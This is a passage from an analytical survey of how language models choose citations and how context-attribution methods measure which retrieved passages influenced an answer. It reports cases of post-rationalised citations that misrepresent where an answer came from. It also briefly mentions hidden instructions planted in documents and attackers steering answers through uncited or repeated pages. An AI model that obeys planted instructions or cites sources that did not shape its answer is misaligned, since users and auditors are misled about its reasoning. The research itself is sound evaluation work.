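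Earlier messages can have a similar effect. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was less likely to follow a contradicting sentence if it had already given its own answer. The citation for its final answer might be the same in both cases.

Other choices affect which sources the model can find. OpenAI lets developers restrict a search to up to 100 websites or block up to 100. Blocked sites don't appear in the citations or the list of pages consulted. ChatGPT also rewrites the user's question before searching. When users asked in Chinese, GPT-5.5 Instant searched only in English in 69.6% of the runs that Jiang and colleagues recorded. In those runs, the user can see that the cited pages are in English but not that the model never searched in Chinese.

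A citation can only point to a document, so it would be unfair to call it faulty for omitting other influences, such as instructions and search queries. Developers would have to disclose those separately, for example by publishing them. The model's written reasoning might mention them, but it can leave out influences too.

### Whether a citation list has to be complete

One reply to this evidence is that citation lists were never meant to be complete. A historian doesn't cite every book that shaped her view of a period, and readers wouldn't want her to. According to OpenAI's documentation, inline citations show only the most relevant references. If 20 pages give the same release date, one link is enough to check it. When two documents both support a fact, *CITECHOICE* (2026) treats the choice between them as a question of who gets credit, since citing either would be correct.

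This is a good reply if citations are meant to help readers check statements, but it is less convincing if they are meant to explain the answer. We can ask the historian why she preferred one account to another, and other historians expect her to mention serious evidence against her view. A reader of a cited answer usually has only the list of citations.

Leaving out a source does little harm when it agrees with the cited one and is no less reliable. It can mislead when the model used the omitted source to choose between two others that conflict. Suppose a search returns two guidelines that give different doses of a drug, along with an anonymous blog post claiming that the first guideline is out of date. The model gives the dose from the second guideline and cites only that guideline. The citation is correct, and it is also faithful because the dose came from there. But a doctor who reads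 the cited guideline doesn't learn that another one gives a different dose, or that the model chose between them because of a blog post. If the post is wrong, an auditor who checks only the cited guideline won't discover that.

Some tests of influence would miss the blog post too. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) counts a source as influential only if the final answer is the one the source argues for. The post argued against one dose without proposing another, so it wouldn't count as influential even if removing it changed the answer.

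Models may be especially likely to leave out sources that disagree. In *Citing Less Critically* (2026), GPT-5.1 used live web search to choose citations for 599 places in scientific papers. About 10% of its choices contrasted with the point in the text, compared with 33% of the human authors' citations. The researchers selected the sample so that a third of the human citations were contrasting, so 33% isn't the normal rate for scientists. The result doesn't show that GPT-5.1 found the contrasting papers it didn't cite, or that they influenced it.

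An answer that omits sources can also hide how many it took to produce a recommendation. Zhen and colleagues found that a brand mentioned in only one cited page appeared in the answer 2.1% of the time, while a brand mentioned in 11 or more appeared 59.9% of the time. The comparison is observational, but if repetition does influence the model, someone could promote a product by publishing many similar pages. If the answer cited only one of them, the reader would not know about the others. Faizan and Alharthi similarly worry that attackers could steer an answer with passages the model retrieves but never cites.

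## Tests that measure how much a source influenced an answer

To find an influential source that the answer doesn't cite, such as the anonymous blog post, an auditor needs to score how much every passage in the context influenced the answer. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) calls this context attribution. Most methods keep the wording of the answer fixed, change the context, and measure how the probability of the answer changes.

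The probability that a model writes answer R when given question Q and context C is p(R | Q, C). It is the product of the probabilities of the tokens in R. This product is tiny for a long answer, so researchers usually work with its logarithm. If the natural logarithm falls by 1, the answer becomes about 2.7 times less likely.

### Removing one source at a time

Faizan and Alharthi's version of leave-one-out counted changed words. The more common version uses probabilities. For a source s, which can be a document, a paragraph or a sentence,

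score(s) = log p(R | Q, C) − log p(R | Q, C without s).

A context of 100 sentences requires 101 runs of the model, one with the full context and one for each missing sentence. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, combined several shortcuts:

- The software saves its intermediate results for the text before the missing sentence, because removing a sentence can't affect what comes earlier. This halves the work and leaves the scores unchanged.
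- It scores whole paragraphs first, then scores sentences only in the paragraphs that mattered most.
- It uses a smaller model from the same family to score the larger model's answer.

Together these can make the calculation over 300 times faster for models with about 70 billion parameters. Using the smaller model is a reasonable way to find the passages that matter most. It is riskier for testing whether the large model needed a passage at all, because a small model probably stores fewer facts and may depend on a passage that the large one doesn't need.

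Removing a sentence can also change the meaning of the others. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." Without the middle sentence, "He" refers to John instead of Charlie. They also point out that a statement can depend on a source through an earlier part of the answer. If a model writes "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old", the age follows from the birth year in the first sentence. Removing the source of the birth year may therefore barely change the probability of the second sentence.

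### Removing random combinations

ContextCite removes many sentences at once:

1. Software makes random versions of the context, keeping each sentence with a probability of one half.
2. The model computes the probability p of the original statement under each version.
3. The software fits a linear formula that predicts p from the sentences present: log(p / (1 − p)) ≈ b + w₁v₁ + … + w_d v_d. Here v₁ is 1 if the first sentence is present and 0 if it isn't, and so on for all d sentences.
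4. The weight w₁ is the first sentence's score.

The fitting method, LASSO, sets most weights to zero, which suits the task because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. This is why Cohen-Wang and colleagues needed only 32 versions of a 98-sentence context about Antarctica. Two of the sentences accounted for most of the answer about the weather there, and the effect of removing both was about equal to the sum of their separate effects.

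In another example, Llama-3-70B answered that Steven Wilson had worked with King Crimson and released a solo album in 2011. As a reader would hope, the highest-scoring sentences gave the album's release date and listed King Crimson among the artists he had worked with.

ContextCite can also find sources that influence an answer without supporting it, a case where an entailment checker would be of little use. Cohen-Wang and colleagues hid instructions in documents to change a model's output, and ContextCite ranked the hidden instruction as the most influential sentence more than 95% of the time.

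### When two passages contain the same fact

Retrieved documents often overlap. As Koopman (2026), in *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness*, notes, the content that answers a question may turn up in several of them. The following numbers are illustrative. Suppose two passages each state the answer, and the model gives that answer these probabilities:

| Passages in the context | Model unsure without a passage | Model already knows the answer |
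|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.40 | 0.93 |
| Passage 1 only | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Passage 2 only | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Both | 0.95 | 0.95 |

For simplicity, we can use probabilities instead of their logarithms. In the middle column, removing either passage lowers the probability from 0.95 to 0.94, so leave-one-out gives each a score of 0.01. Yet the two together raise the probability from 0.40 to 0.95.

Shapley values, from cooperative game theory, avoid this by averaging each passage's contribution over the orders in which the passages could be added. If passage 1 is added first, it contributes 0.94 − 0.40 = 0.54. If it is added second, it contributes 0.95 − 0.94 = 0.01. Its Shapley value is the average, (0.54 + 0.01) / 2 = 0.275. Passage 2 gets the same value, and the two add up to the full increase of 0.55.

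For k passages, let v(S) be the probability of the answer when the context contains only the set S. The Shapley value of passage i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (k − |S| − 1)! / k!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)],

where the sum covers every set S that excludes passage i, and |S| is the number of passages in it. An exact calculation needs v for every possible set. That is 1,024 sets for ten passages and over a million for twenty, so researchers rely on approximations. Randl and colleagues, who used Shapley values for the comparison with search rankings, note that one step of their calculation treats the documents as independent, which they call unrealistic.

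The example also separates necessity from sufficiency. Necessity is what the answer loses without the passage, and sufficiency is what the passage adds on its own. With two passages, the Shapley value is simply the average of the two effects:

| Score for each passage | Model unsure without a passage | Model already knows the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity (leave-one-out) | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Sufficiency | 0.54 | 0.01 |
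| Shapley value | 0.275 | 0.01 |

In the last column, the Shapley value also falls to 0.01, although both passages still state the answer and the reader could check it against either. Averaging over combinations accounts for a second passage because some combinations leave that passage out, but it can't account for the model's memory, which is present in every combination.

A score of 0.01 could therefore mean that the passage is irrelevant, that another passage contains the same fact, or that the model had already learned the fact in training. It would help to report the scores together with the answer's probability when no passages are given, since a value of 0.93 would make the last explanation much more likely. That value still wouldn't prove that the model relied on its training when it had the passages.

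A Shapley value of 0.275 also does not prove that the model used both passages. The four probabilities would be the same if the model had copied the answer from passage 1 and ignored passage 2, but could copy it equally well from passage 2 when that was the only passage.

ContextCite has a different problem with repeated facts. Its linear formula assumes that the passages' effects add up, but they don't when the passages repeat the same fact. When fitted to all four probabilities in the "unsure" column without LASSO's penalty, the formula gives the passages equal weights but predicts 0.58 with neither passage, instead of the true 0.40. With more copies, the random versions may not show the effect at all. If ten sentences state the fact, only one version in 1,024 removes them all, so a set of 32 has about a 3% chance of including one. Cohen-Wang and colleagues acknowledge the weakness and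 suggest holding back a few versions to test the formula's predictions. This is good advice, but the held-back versions probably wouldn't show the effect either.

Some methods with Shapley in their name measure something other than a source's influence on the answer. *MaxShapley* (2025) breaks an answer into key points, has a language model score how well each source supports each point, and uses the scores to divide credit among the sources. This is sensible if the aim is to pay publishers fairly, but it measures support rather than influence. *TokenShapley* (2025) compares the answering model's internal representations of the answer with those of the context, and computes Shapley values for a simpler nearest-neighbour model built from them. Readers should therefore check what v measures before interpreting a Shapley value.

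### Necessity and sufficiency in practice

Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, measure both properties by the accuracy of the model's answers. They take the passages that a method ranks highest and compute

sufficiency = (accuracy with only those passages − accuracy with none) / (accuracy with all − accuracy with none)

necessity = (accuracy with all − accuracy without those passages) / (accuracy with all − accuracy with none).

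Sufficiency and necessity both equal 1 if the top passages account for everything the context contributed. When Qwen3-32B, an open model, had six passages per question, the top three chosen by one method had a sufficiency of 1.00 and a necessity of 0.44. The model did as well with only those three as with all six, but it kept more than half of the benefit of the context without them, presumably because the other three contained some of the same information.

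That method was *TracLLM* (2025), designed for long contexts. It splits the context in half, scores each half, keeps the best-scoring parts and splits them again until it reaches single passages. In Trinh and colleagues' implementation, a passage's score is the larger of its sufficiency and twice its necessity, both in logarithms. In the illustrative example with an unsure model, TracLLM would give each passage a score of log(0.94 / 0.40), or 0.85, while leave-one-out in logarithms would give 0.01. Taking the larger value is a simple way to avoid missing a fact that several passages repeat, but it can't help when the model would give the same answer without them.

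### Comparing the answer with and without the context

A cheaper test runs the model twice, with all the passages and with none. For a disputed token t, such as the year in "released in 1977", it computes

change(t) = log p(t | question, passages, answer so far) − log p(t | question, answer so far).

A large positive value means that the passages made the year much more likely. A value near zero suggests that the model would have written the year without them. Some versions instead compare the model's uncertainty, measured as entropy, H = −Σ p log p, where p is the probability of each possible next token. Entropy is low when one token has most of the probability.

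Looking at one token avoids averaging over words such as "released" and "in", which are little help in finding where the year came from. But the test treats the context as a single block, so it can't show which of five passages influenced the answer.

### Fewer model runs, and the access they need

*Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, November 2026) describes a way to estimate every leave-one-out score at once. The method assigns each piece of the context a number w, from 0 (fully present) to 1 (removed), which controls how much attention the model can pay to that piece. A Taylor series then approximates the answer's log-probability near the full context. Its first-order terms give the slope of the log-probability with respect to each w, and later terms add curvature, interactions between pairs of pieces, and higher-order effects.

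Backpropagation, a standard technique, computes all the slopes in about the time of a few ordinary runs. There are too many higher terms to compute separately, so the algorithm turns all the dials in random directions and averages the results. For an error of about ε, it needs on the order of √log(1/ε) / ε runs, regardless of the length of the context. Liaw and colleagues prove that no algorithm with the same kind of access can do better by more than a constant factor.

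The guarantee depends on an assumption that Liaw and colleagues call stability, which is that the higher terms shrink quickly. They tested the method on one prompt with 12 passages, using Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model. The prompt asked what colour a ceramic coating turns when heated, and only passage 7 contained the answer. They computed the effect of that passage exactly and estimated the other 11. They describe the test as a proof of concept and say that computing all 12 scores directly might have been faster. The theorem matters more for contexts with thousands of pieces, but nobody has yet tested the method on those. The method estimates leave-one-out scores, so even a perfect estimate would be 0.01 for each passage in the illustrative example.

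Access is often a bigger obstacle than speed. Abbas and colleagues say that closed frontier models don't expose the token probabilities these tests need. An auditor could instead generate many answers with and without a passage and count how often the original answer appears. This would easily detect a drop in the answer's probability from 0.94 to 0.40, but reliably detecting a drop from 0.95 to 0.94 would take about 8,000 answers under each condition.

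*Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that needs only the model's text. The method trains a separate network to recognise which prompts and responses belong together, then uses it to pick out the prompt sentences that best match part of a response. The paper rightly calls this observational attribution as opposed to causal modelling, because a passage that agrees with the answer could score well whether or not the model used it.

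| Method | Model runs for one answer | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | One per source, plus one | Token probabilities |
| ContextCite | 32 to 256 | Token probabilities |
| Exact Shapley values | 2ᵏ for k sources | Token probabilities |
| With and without context | 2 | Token probabilities |
| Liaw and colleagues' method | Doesn't grow with the context | Gradients and control of attention |
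| Rezaee and colleagues' method | None after training | Text only |

### Scores after a model learns the fact

The illustrative example implies that a passage's score should fall once a model has learned the passage's content. Trinh and colleagues tested this in July 2026 by fine-tuning three open models, Llama-3-8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, on documents about cybersecurity. The training worked, since Qwen3-8B's accuracy on multiple-choice questions without any passage rose from 53.8% to 96.8%.

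They then gave each model six passages per question, three from the training documents and three from documents it had not seen in that training. They scored the passages with ContextCite, AttriBoT, TracLLM and TokenShapley before and after fine-tuning. Scores from the first three, which use the answer's probability, fell after training, as expected, while TokenShapley's changed only slightly.

The order of the passages also changed. Trinh and colleagues scored the agreement between the two rankings, giving most weight to the top places, with 1 meaning identical. The scores ranged from 0.34 to 0.56. Two random rankings of six passages would score about 0.33 on average, so the lowest scores are barely above chance. Repeating the test after fine-tuning on unrelated documents would show how much of the shift comes from the added knowledge and how much from retraining in general.

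Trinh and colleagues regard the shift as a failure, because a passage that helps answer the question should keep its score. Cohen-Wang and colleagues had earlier described the same behaviour as "unintuitive" for users. Trinh and colleagues are right if the score is meant to identify useful evidence, but if it is meant to measure influence, a lower score may be correct because the retrained model needs the passage less. In either case, an auditor shouldn't reuse influence scores after a developer updates the model.

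Trinh and colleagues also tested whether the scores could show if the model took a passage's content from the context or already had it in memory. They added rules that turned each passage's score into one of these two labels. For AttriBoT, for example, a passage with more than its equal share of the total score was labelled as context, and any other as memory. There were equal numbers of both kinds, so guessing would be right half the time. The best result was 0.52, from TokenShapley on Llama-3-8B, and other cut-offs didn't help.

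This result is less damaging than it looks. The correct label recorded whether a passage came from the training documents, not whether the model used it when answering. The researchers also kept only questions that the fine-tuned model could answer with no passages at all. The model may have needed neither kind of passage for those questions, so removing either would change little and their scores would be similar. The test does show that a low score is poor evidence that a model learned the passage's content in training.

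### Predicting which answers came from memory

Abbas and colleagues compared ten methods on the claims from their substitution test, which are labeled by whether the model kept its original value after the passages changed. They report AUROC, the chance that a method gives a randomly chosen memory-based claim a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen context-based one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is perfect.

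| What the method measures | Average AUROC over six models |
|---|---|
| Change at the disputed token, with and without context (two versions) | 0.788 and 0.789 |
| The same kind of change over a whole sentence (two versions) | 0.669 and 0.699 |
| Sufficiency | 0.674 |
| Leave-one-out (two versions) | 0.613 and 0.615 |
| Necessity | 0.594 |
| Support, from an entailment checker | 0.514 |
| A likelihood margin designed for choosing between memory and passages | 0.462 |

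Abbas and colleagues also ran ContextCite on Qwen2.5-7B, with 64 random versions of the context per claim. It scored 0.507, with a 95% interval from 0.413 to 0.605, so it did no better than guessing. For most of the other methods, they computed the quantity involved with their own code instead of running the published system. A low score in the table is therefore stronger evidence against a quantity, such as the drop after removing a passage, than against a particular system.

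Their explanation for the weak results from removal is plausible. Taking away a passage that says 1977 removes support for 1977, but it doesn't make the model choose between 1977 and another year. If a second passage also says 1977, the probability of that answer may hardly change, as in the illustrative example.

The token-level result is the best in the table, but it probably measures what the model knew more than what it used. On the five larger models, the change in entropy at the disputed token predicted the labels with an average AUROC of 0.77. The entropy with no passages in the context did equally well, even though it can't show whether the model used a passage. When the passages were present, the entropy's AUROC was close to chance.

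This is likely because a model confident about a year is more inclined to reject a false one. The test can detect that confidence in advance. Abbas and colleagues reached much the same conclusion after splitting Qwen2.5-7B's claims by whether the model could produce the value unaided. The AUROC was 0.812 for claims where it couldn't, but only 0.651 for claims where it could, which are the ones where we most want to know which source it used.

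The method would also be hard to use in practice because an auditor, unlike the researchers, wouldn't know which number had been altered. When the software had to check every number in the answer, the AUROC for Qwen2.5-7B fell from 0.760 to 0.668.

If missing a memory-based claim is c times as bad as flagging a sound one, flagging suspicious claims is worthwhile only when more than 1 / (1 + c) of the flags are correct. When the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50%, and no model got above 45%. Weighting them equally seems too strict for an audit, where a false flag only means that someone checks a good citation. With a miss counted as three times as bad as a false flag, flagging reduced the total weighted error by 32% for Qwen2.5-14B but did not reduce it for the 7B model.

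### A contradiction that the checker missed

Abbas and colleagues attribute the entailment checker's result of 0.514 to how post-rationalised citations are chosen. The model picks them to match the answer, so they pass the check. They call this "agreement by construction".

The reasoning is sound for ordinary answers, but it can't explain this experiment. The researchers had replaced the original value in every passage, so none of Qwen2.5-7B's 35 memory-based claims cited a passage containing its value, while 96.5% of the cited context-based claims did. An accurate checker should therefore have separated the two groups almost perfectly.

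The checker gave the memory-based claims a higher average entailment score than the context-based ones, 0.329 against 0.214. It missed contradictions in the memory-based group, and the low score for the context-based group suggests that it often missed support too. Abbas and colleagues tried three more checkers, and the average AUROC across all four was 0.532. All four were fairly small models, which may have difficulty when a long passage differs from the claim by one number. The experiment didn't test a large language model as a checker.

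The chance-level result is thus evidence of poor checking. The argument that a passage's support for a claim can't show whether the model used the passage doesn't depend on that result. The researchers could test the structural explanation directly by running a good checker on the original answers and unedited passages, then seeing whether its scores predict which claims stay the same after the edit. We would expect the scores not to predict this.

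### Reading the source from the model's internal state

In *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026) report much better results. They trained probes, which are simple classifiers that take as input the numbers a model computes internally while writing. For Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, the probes distinguished memory from context with a macro-F1 score, which gives both classes equal weight, of about 0.95 out of 1.

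Brink and colleagues built the training data so that each answer had only one possible source. They checked whether the model could name a person, place or other entity without help. If it could, they deleted the name from the passage, so a correct answer had to come from memory. Otherwise, they left the name in, and a correct answer had to come from the passage. This gave them 24,000 to 27,000 examples per model.

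This design has an advantage over the substitution test because the probe is trained on cases without any conflict, so its labels don't depend on how a model reacts to a false statement. The probes were also 92% to over 99% accurate on two other sets of questions, although each set again had only one available source.

However, the label always matches whether the passage contains the answer, so a probe could do well by detecting that the answer is in the passage, without detecting whether the model took it from there. Brink and colleagues tested for a crude form of this with passages that contained the answer's words in an unrelated context. The linear probe's score fell to 0.724, and a more complex version's fell to 0.541, close to chance. The linear probe evidently detects more than matching words, but they still cause it to make errors fairly often.

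When the passage was helpful and the model also had an answer in memory, the probe labelled 87.1% of answers as coming from the context. Brink and colleagues take this to mean that models usually rely on the passage in such cases. They may be right, since models often follow a passage that contradicts their memory. But nobody knows where those answers came from, so we can't say how many of the labels are correct. This is the situation in the Berlin example, and the one Abbas and colleagues found hardest.

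The studies also differ in the claims and signals they used. Brink and colleagues excluded numbers and dates, while Abbas and colleagues tested only numbers. The probe uses internal states, which may contain information that the output probabilities lack. Abbas and colleagues say they did not test any method of that kind. On an existing set of questions where a false statement contradicted the model's memory, the probes scored between 0.77 and 0.81, well below 0.95, even though the answers to these questions show which source the model followed.

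The results are therefore compatible. A probe can recognise the source of an answer when only one source was available, but nobody has shown that it can do so when both sources were available and agreed. A useful next step would be to run the probe on the original answers from a substitution test, before anyone edits the passages. This would require an open model, because the probe needs access to internal states. Each model also needs its own probe, which may have to be trained again if the model is retrained.

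## How a model decides to cite, and attempts to tie citations to use

A probe can show that a model's internal state contains information about where an answer came from, but not that this information affects the citation mark. To find out what produces the mark, researchers have to change the internal state and see whether the mark changes. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) did this for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

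### Activation patching

A model like Llama processes text in layers, and at each token it keeps a running list of numbers that every layer adds to. Attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens. Feed-forward blocks transform the information at a single token, and they seem to hold much of what the model learned in training. Activation patching copies some of these numbers from one run of the model into another:

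1. The researchers ask "What is the capital of Uganda?" and supply the document "Kampala is the capital of Uganda." The model answers and starts a citation.
2. They ask again with an irrelevant sentence of the same form, such as "Paris is the capital of France." The model ends its sentence without citing anything.
3. They repeat one of the runs, but replace the output of one component with its output from the other run.
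4. They measure how far this moves the model towards citing or away from it.

The measurement uses logits, the raw scores that a model gives to possible next tokens. Let D be the logit of the opening bracket that starts a citation minus the logit of the full stop that would end the sentence. Then

score = (D patched − D irrelevant) / (D relevant − D irrelevant).

Suppose D is 4 with the relevant document and −2 with the irrelevant one. If patching one component in the irrelevant run raises D to 1, the score is (1 + 2) / (4 + 2) = 0.5, so that component restores half of the difference. Patching from the relevant run into the irrelevant one shows which components are enough to produce a citation, and patching in the other direction shows which are necessary.

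### From a matching name to a citation

Van Dort and Heuss found that the process starts at the name "Uganda" in the document, where a feed-forward block in the first layer adds information. Attention then carries this information to "Uganda" in the question. Although the question is worded the same in both runs, copying the internal state at that word between runs was enough to restore or remove the citation. That state seems to record that the document has already mentioned the country.

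The middle layers, roughly 10 to 20, contain many components that each contribute a little. Disrupting one attention head in layer 15 removed more than 60% of the citation behaviour, but no head could produce a citation alone, and most of the helpful ones restored only 10% to 30% of the difference. We would expect this if the model cites only when several conditions all hold. The decision forms late, at the last tokens of the answer, where a few components make the bracket score higher than the full stop. Some of them may only lower the score of the full stop, which the measurement can't distinguish from raising the score of the bracket.

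The researchers then strengthened or weakened the components they had found, by multiplying their outputs by a constant.

| Multiplier | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | Single-document questions where the model had left out a citation | More than 90% of the missing citations appeared |
| 0.6 | 13 spurious citations | 9 disappeared |
| 1.2 | 6,808 HotpotQA questions with several documents | The share of answers citing all the required documents and no others rose from 0.001 to 0.024 |

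These results confirm that the components affect citing, but adjusting them does little to fix citation errors. Across the full set of single-document questions, strengthening the components produced more correct citations but also slightly more spurious ones, and weakening them reduced both. The multiplier therefore raises or lowers citation in general. On HotpotQA, the strict score rose more than twentyfold but reached only 2.4%, although the true figure may be somewhat higher because the software didn't count phrases such as "from Document 1".

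### Does citing run in parallel with answering?

Van Dort and Heuss conclude that a separate process, based on shallow matching, can generate the citation in parallel with the answer. If so, a citation would reveal little about how the model reached its answer, even when both are correct. They conclude this mainly because a faithful citation should depend heavily on the model's internal state at the answer itself, and this state was not among the strongest influences on the citation.

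The experiment doesn't establish this conclusion, though it may be right. Showing that two processes are separate requires locating both, and the researchers acknowledge that they did not map the one that produces the answer. A model would also begin to look up the answer in the document by matching "Uganda" with "Uganda", so the same match could contribute to both the citation and the answer.

The choice of irrelevant documents also limits what the experiment could find. Each one replaced a sentence about a capital with another sentence about a capital, changing only the names. Patching detects components whose output differs between the two runs. If the model also checks that the document is about capitals, patching would miss that check because its result would be the same in both runs. A better comparison would include a document that mentions Uganda but not its capital. A model that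 relies only on the name would still cite it.

The steering results are mixed on whether citing and answering are separate processes. Strengthening the components had almost no effect on the answers to single-document questions, which fits with separate processes. On HotpotQA, however, strengthening them raised the share of correct answers from 0.55 to 0.64, and weakening them to suppress spurious citations slightly reduced accuracy. Some of the components may therefore also help with answering.

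The results also come from only one model, with 8 billion parameters, which is a reason for caution. More importantly, the researchers located the components using prompts with a single document, so the model only had to decide whether to cite, not which passage to cite. They used several documents in the HotpotQA test, but only to see what happened when they strengthened the components they had already found, and they didn't examine how the model chooses between passages. Planting tests measure that choice. If citation starts with matching names, that would help explain why a few planted words can redirect a citation, but nobody has traced this redirection inside a model.

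Researchers could directly test whether answering and citing are separate processes by disabling the attention heads that copy text out of long contexts. *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (2026) describes earlier work that identified a small set of these heads. The test would use questions that the model can't answer from memory. If the answers failed but the citations stayed the same, that would be good evidence that the two processes are separate.

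### Internal signs of a bad citation

Even without a full map of the process, an auditor might be able to detect bad citations from internal measurements. Dassen, Kotula and colleagues (2026), in *FACTUM*, tried this with Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.1-8B, which wrote long reports from up to 15 documents. They took four measurements at the moment the model writes the number in a citation:

- how similar the model's state is to the document text it is attending to
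- how much attention goes to the very first token of the input, which models seem to use when combining information
- how large a change the feed-forward blocks make, as a sign of how strongly the model's stored knowledge is involved
- whether the changes from attention and from the feed-forward blocks point in the same direction.

A classifier then combined these to predict whether the citation was bad. For the 8B model, the best version had an AUROC of 0.737 and a precision of 0.334. Dassen and colleagues suggest that a system could print an asterisk next to suspect citations. At that precision, two out of three asterisks would mark good citations. The classifier does better than chance, since about 19% of the model's citations were bad, but readers would probably soon learn to ignore the asterisks.

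"Bad" means that the cited document doesn't support the statement, as judged by a larger Llama model. The labels don't show whether the answering model used the document. The most interesting result is that stored knowledge was more active for correct citations than for incorrect ones. Dassen and colleagues take this to mean that memory confirms what the model reads, but post-rationalised citations could show the same pattern if the model already knew the fact. A detector trained on these labels could give such citations its best scores.

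They also report that the signs of a correct citation change with model size. In the 3B model, attention and the feed-forward blocks tend to agree when a citation is correct, whereas the 8B model's best classifier associated correct citations with less agreement. The evidence for this change is thin, because two other classifiers for the 8B model associated correct citations with more agreement, and one of them had an AUROC of 0.736, almost identical to the best classifier's.

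### Computing the citation from the model's internals

Internal measurements can also replace the model's own citation marks. *Model Internals-based Answer Attribution for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Qi, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) introduced one such method, MIRAGE. The model writes an answer without citations, and software then adds them in two steps.

The first step finds the words that depend on the context. For each token of the answer, the software compares the model's predictions with and without the retrieved documents:

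mᵢ = KL(predictions with documents ‖ predictions without documents).

KL divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities are the same and grows as they differ. Tokens with a high m go on to the second step, which looks for the part of the context responsible. Let y be the token the model wrote and y* the one it would have written without the documents. For each context token j, the software computes

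aⱼ = ‖∇ⱼ [p(y) − p(y*)]‖,

which measures how strongly a tiny change to token j would affect the model's preference for y over y*. The documents containing the highest-scoring tokens become the citations.

Here the citation is tied to the computation, so the model can't add one just for show. But the connection is limited. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) point out in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* that scores of this type often measure local sensitivity, which may differ from the effect of a change people care about, such as deleting a passage. Their company, Guide Labs, tries to solve this problem during training. Its model, Steerling-8B, trains on text with some tokens masked, so it learns to represent missing information. Removing part of the input is then normal for the model, which should make the resulting scores easier to trust. But a developer has to train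 the model this way from the start.

Qi and colleagues checked MIRAGE against human judgments on 1,144 examples in five languages. In its better configurations, it agreed with the annotators 83% to 87% of the time, compared with 84% for an entailment checker with machine translation. MIRAGE was designed to measure whether the model used a document, but the annotators judged whether the document supported the answer. Its score therefore reflects how well it finds support, which is also what an entailment checker does.

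MIRAGE also has to handle answers that the model already knows. In the Berlin example, the predictions with and without the documents would be nearly the same, so m would be close to zero. With a fixed threshold, the software would probably leave the answer uncited. Wallat and colleagues recommend this for answers from memory, but it gives the reader nothing to check. The version of MIRAGE that needs no human-labelled examples sets its threshold at one standard deviation above the average m for that answer. Because this threshold is relative, some token will usually exceed it, and the answer will get a citation even when the documents hardly mattered.

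### Choosing citations by removing text

Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, let the model propose its own citations and use ablation to choose among them. For a statement r, a full context C and a set of cited sentences E, they calculate

reward = log p(r | E) − log p(r | C without E).

The reward adds together the necessity and the sufficiency of the cited sentences. For each statement, the model samples ten possible sets of citations, many of them duplicates, and the software keeps the set with the highest reward. The wording of the answer doesn't change. A second version trains the model to prefer the winning citations, so that it can write them without the extra sampling.

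The method raised the citation F1 score, which combines recall and precision, from 73.8 to 77.5 with sampling, and to 79.1 with both training and sampling. GPT-4o calculated these scores by judging whether the cited sentences supported each statement. So the reward measures how much the cited sentences influence the model, but the published improvement is in how well they support the statements. ContextCite's lower score of 68.9 also measures support, so it doesn't show that ContextCite is worse at finding the sentences that influenced the answer.

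Sampling guarantees only that the chosen set scores higher than the other candidates. If none of them includes the real source, the software still picks one. The trained version doesn't calculate the reward when it answers, so it offers no guarantee for any particular citation. The reward also has the same weakness as ablation when the model can answer from its training alone, because every candidate then scores close to zero.

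Repeated facts cause a different problem. In the earlier illustrative example with an unsure model, two passages state the same fact. Citing only one gives a reward of log(0.94 / 0.94), which is zero, because the model can still answer from the other. Citing both gives log(0.95 / 0.40), or 0.87. The reward therefore favours citing every copy, which may be one reason the winning citations tended to be longer. When Chuang and colleagues trained on these citations without correcting for length, the model learned to cite more text instead of better text, and its F1 score on HotpotQA was 60.5, against 71.5 with the correction.

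### Choosing the evidence before writing

MIRAGE and SelfCite start from a finished statement, whereas *Attribute First, then Generate* chooses the citations before any writing. The model selects short passages, groups them into a plan with one group per sentence, and then writes each sentence from its group.

This guarantees that the selection came first. The writing step is less constrained than the description suggests, because the model receives the documents with the selected passages highlighted, cut off after the last highlight, and can still read the text around them. Annotators found 109 sentences that their citations didn't fully support. About 42% of these had partial support, and the missing details usually came from text close to the highlights, so the model evidently does read that text.

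The version that people evaluated linked sentences to citations even more loosely. Gemini listed the highlights for a sentence and then wrote the sentence in the same step, so the citations reflected the model's stated plan, which it might not have followed.

Slobodkin and colleagues had annotators check whether citations fully supported each sentence. For answers to questions, they found full support for 94.4% of the evidence-first system's sentences, compared with 87.6% for a system that writes citations as it goes. For summaries of several documents, the figures were 79.9% and 89.3%. The second system did better on summaries partly because it cites whole documents, which contain more text that could support a sentence. For questions, its citations averaged 2,153 tokens per sentence, compared with 48 for the evidence-first system.

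A researcher could test whether the model uses a highlighted passage by altering a fact in it after the selection step and checking whether the written sentence changes. Even if the sentence changed every time, the test wouldn't explain why the model selected that passage. A model that already has "Berlin" in memory may highlight the one passage that contains that answer and skip four that contain a different one. The sentence would then come from the highlighted passage, but the model would have chosen the passage to fit the answer.

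### Rewarding faithful search

Developers could instead change what they reward during training, since rewarding search agents only for correct answers had no detectable benefit for their citations. In *Beyond Correctness*, Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025) trained a search agent with VERITAS, a method that also rewards the reasoning the agent writes between searches. One reward depends on whether the reasoning properly uses the documents just retrieved. Another depends on whether the final answer appears in the reasoning before it.

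On average over seven sets of questions, the score for using retrieved documents, as judged by a language model, rose from 0.608 to 0.697. The share of correct answers, as measured by a simple text match, rose from 0.431 to 0.447. Some of the first increase may be specific to the judge, because Zhou and colleagues used the same judge model to train the agent and to evaluate it afterwards. However, that judge agreed with a human annotator on 91 of 100 examples.

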